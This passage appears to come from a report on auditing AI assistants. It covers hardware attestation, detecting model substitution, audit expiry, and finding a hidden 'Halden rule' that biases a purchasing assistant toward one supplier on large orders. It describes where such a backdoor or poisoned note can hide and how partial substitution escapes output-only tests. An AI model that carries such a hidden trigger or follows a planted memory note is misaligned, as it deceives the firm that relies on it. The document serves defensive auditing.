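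*AEX* (2026) describes signed records that link a request sent to a provider's interface with the response. A customer can use them to detect many attempts by an intermediary to rewrite the request or the response. The records don't prove which weights produced the response, or that the provider added no hidden prompt or retrieved text. If the signer is dishonest, the records prove only that it signed them.

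Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that produces a cryptographic statement of the code it started with and the code it is running. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can then verify that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses this to link an audit to the model that later runs, so an operator could prove after an accident that the model involved had passed the audit.

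The main obstacle is computing power, since these environments have been much weaker than the graphics processors that normally run large models. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) proposes dividing the work between the two. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* ran on ordinary processors and had to use a compressed model. A version for suitable graphics processors would probably still have a fivefold overhead. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither Google's nor Amazon's main AI service offers attested answers at its interface, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document such a feature. It estimates that providers could comply if a regulator required them to offer attested answers within two to three years.

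*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a less demanding design for models on local devices, which checks a few randomly chosen layers at a time for a watermark. If one of 32 layers has been replaced and each round checks four, the chance of missing it is 87.5% (28/32) in one round but less than 5% over 23 rounds. This assumes the check always recognises a changed layer, but an edit to seven neurons might leave the watermark readable.

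Attestation also covers only the parts it measures. Even if the hardware attests to the weights and the software, a poisoned memory note still enters as ordinary input, and the model processes it.

An auditor can compare the host's answers with those expected from the advertised model without the host's help. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the substitutes a host might use, such as a smaller model, a compressed copy or a fine-tuned variant. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only the returned text from the host, but the auditor must have the advertised model's weights to calculate how likely each answer was. An outsider therefore cannot use the test to audit a closed model.

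Partial substitution is hard to catch. If a host sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model, an auditor who collects 200 answers will get about two from the substitute. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that output-only tests are often not very robust. A fine-tuned copy with the Halden rule would be even harder to catch, since it can answer every small order exactly as the original would.

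An honest host may also add its own default system prompt or use different sampling settings, so a good substitution test has to tolerate such differences. It could therefore pass an assistant whose prompt contains the line about Halden, because the assistant runs the right model and the test checks only that.

The most informative record for rules outside the weights is a log of the exact text or tokens the model received. In the purchasing case, the log would show a line about Halden whether it came from the prompt, a guideline, a tool or a note. But a customer of a closed model can log only the text it sends, and the provider may add more afterwards. For rules in the weights, the log shows at most the trigger.

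An audit of these logs can only go back as far as someone has kept them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), reports that customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5. If a provider deletes its records after 30 days and the firm keeps none, nobody can trace an order in June to a web page the assistant read in March.

### How soon a verdict expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend certificates that name the model version, safety settings and route of deployment, and that lapse when any of these changes materially. There is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change.

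The EU Code sets a slower schedule. A developer must update its report when new tools or integrations materially change the risk, and before release if the change is deliberate. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI added an always-on agent product to the GPT-6 Astra card 26 days after publishing the card, even though the product used the same model. A six-month cycle would be far too slow to track an assistant that saves notes every day.

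*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates audits of models as the quickest to lose their value, ahead of audits of the surrounding systems and of governance. Weights change less often than prompts or memory, but the rating is based on how well a finding about behaviour holds up as new attacks appear. A hash match stays valid as long as the file is unchanged, while a finding of no trigger becomes weaker evidence when somebody invents a new way of planting one. For the Halden rule, the firm needs both an unchanged file and a search that would have recognised the rule.

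### Who could have found the Halden rule

The table applies this to the purchasing assistant. The last column gives the event after which a clean audit of each part's contents no longer applies.

| Placement | Who could have found the rule | How | What removes it | A clean verdict lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer or an auditor it admits; the firm, if it runs the model locally | Comparison with a trusted copy; tests with large orders | A clean model or adapter | The file changes, or a new kind of edit becomes known |
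| System prompt | Any employee with access to it | Reading; comparison with earlier versions | Deleting the line and restricting who can edit | The next edit |
| Retrieval corpus | Purchasing staff | Reading the guidelines and asking who added the paragraph | Deleting every copy and rebuilding the search index | The next document |
| Tool definition | The firm or the tool's vendor | Reading the definition as the model receives it | Restoring a reviewed definition or removing the tool | The next update, unless the firm pins the definition |
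| Agent memory | The firm or the employee concerned | Reading the notes and tracing their sources | Deleting the note and everything derived from it | The next session that saves a note |

The employee may be the best auditor of the memory, because she knows she never said that she prefers Halden for large purchases. A security specialist reading that entry would find it plausible. Purchasing staff have a similar advantage with the guidelines, because they would know whether a framework contract exists.

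The firm could also find the rule in any of the five places without reading anything, if it suspected that the size of an order mattered. It would run a copy of the complete assistant on pairs of trial orders that have the same quotes but fall on either side of €10,000. If Halden wins only the larger orders, the firm can look for the cause by removing one part at a time and repeating the pairs:

1. Start with an empty memory.
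2. Disconnect the retrieval corpus.
3. Replace the tool definitions with plain ones.
4. Replace the system prompt with a minimal one.
5. Use a different model.

If the preference disappears at the first step, the rule was probably in memory, and so on down the list. If it lasts until the fifth step, the rule is likely in the weights, the chat template or something the provider adds, and a customer of a closed model can't tell which without help. The procedure can give the wrong answer when the rule has several copies or its trigger is spread over two parts. In those cases, the firm should also restore each part separately to an otherwise clean system, and then try pairs of parts.

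A firm with no reason to think about order size would probably never run these pairs. It would then depend on someone to read the four kinds of text and on the developer to inspect the weights.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers object that deep access could leak their weights and methods. The objection is serious because stolen weights can't be recalled. Brundage and colleagues reply that financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already work with secrets. They suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, use monitored computers, and divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. OpenMined, which makes software for such arrangements, has tested one with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that weren't in production.

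Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold text from an auditor. A business can show an auditor its system prompt under a confidentiality agreement without publishing it. Tool vendors already send their tool definitions to every customer's model, so they have little reason to keep the definitions secret, although the code behind the tools may be a trade secret.

The privacy objection applies mainly to memory and logs, which may record an employee's health problems alongside her preferred suppliers. A firm can run a scanner on its own machines and show the auditor only the flagged notes, or ask employees to review their own notes. Deleting logs early protects privacy but also destroys evidence. A reasonable compromise is to delete the conversation and keep a short provenance record of which document led to which note. That record can also reveal personal information, so the firm should restrict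 access to it.

For a small business, the hardest objection to an audit is its cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lowest assurance level costs at least $300,000, far more than a check on an assistant that buys chairs would be worth. But customers of the same model can share an audit of its weights. If 10,000 businesses split the cost of a $1 million audit, each would pay $100. To rely on the audit, each would need to confirm that it was using the audited model.

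The firm can't share the cost of checking its own guidelines and memory in this way, but it doesn't need specialists to read them. An employee could read even a long set of guidelines in a few days, and would then only need to read the additions.
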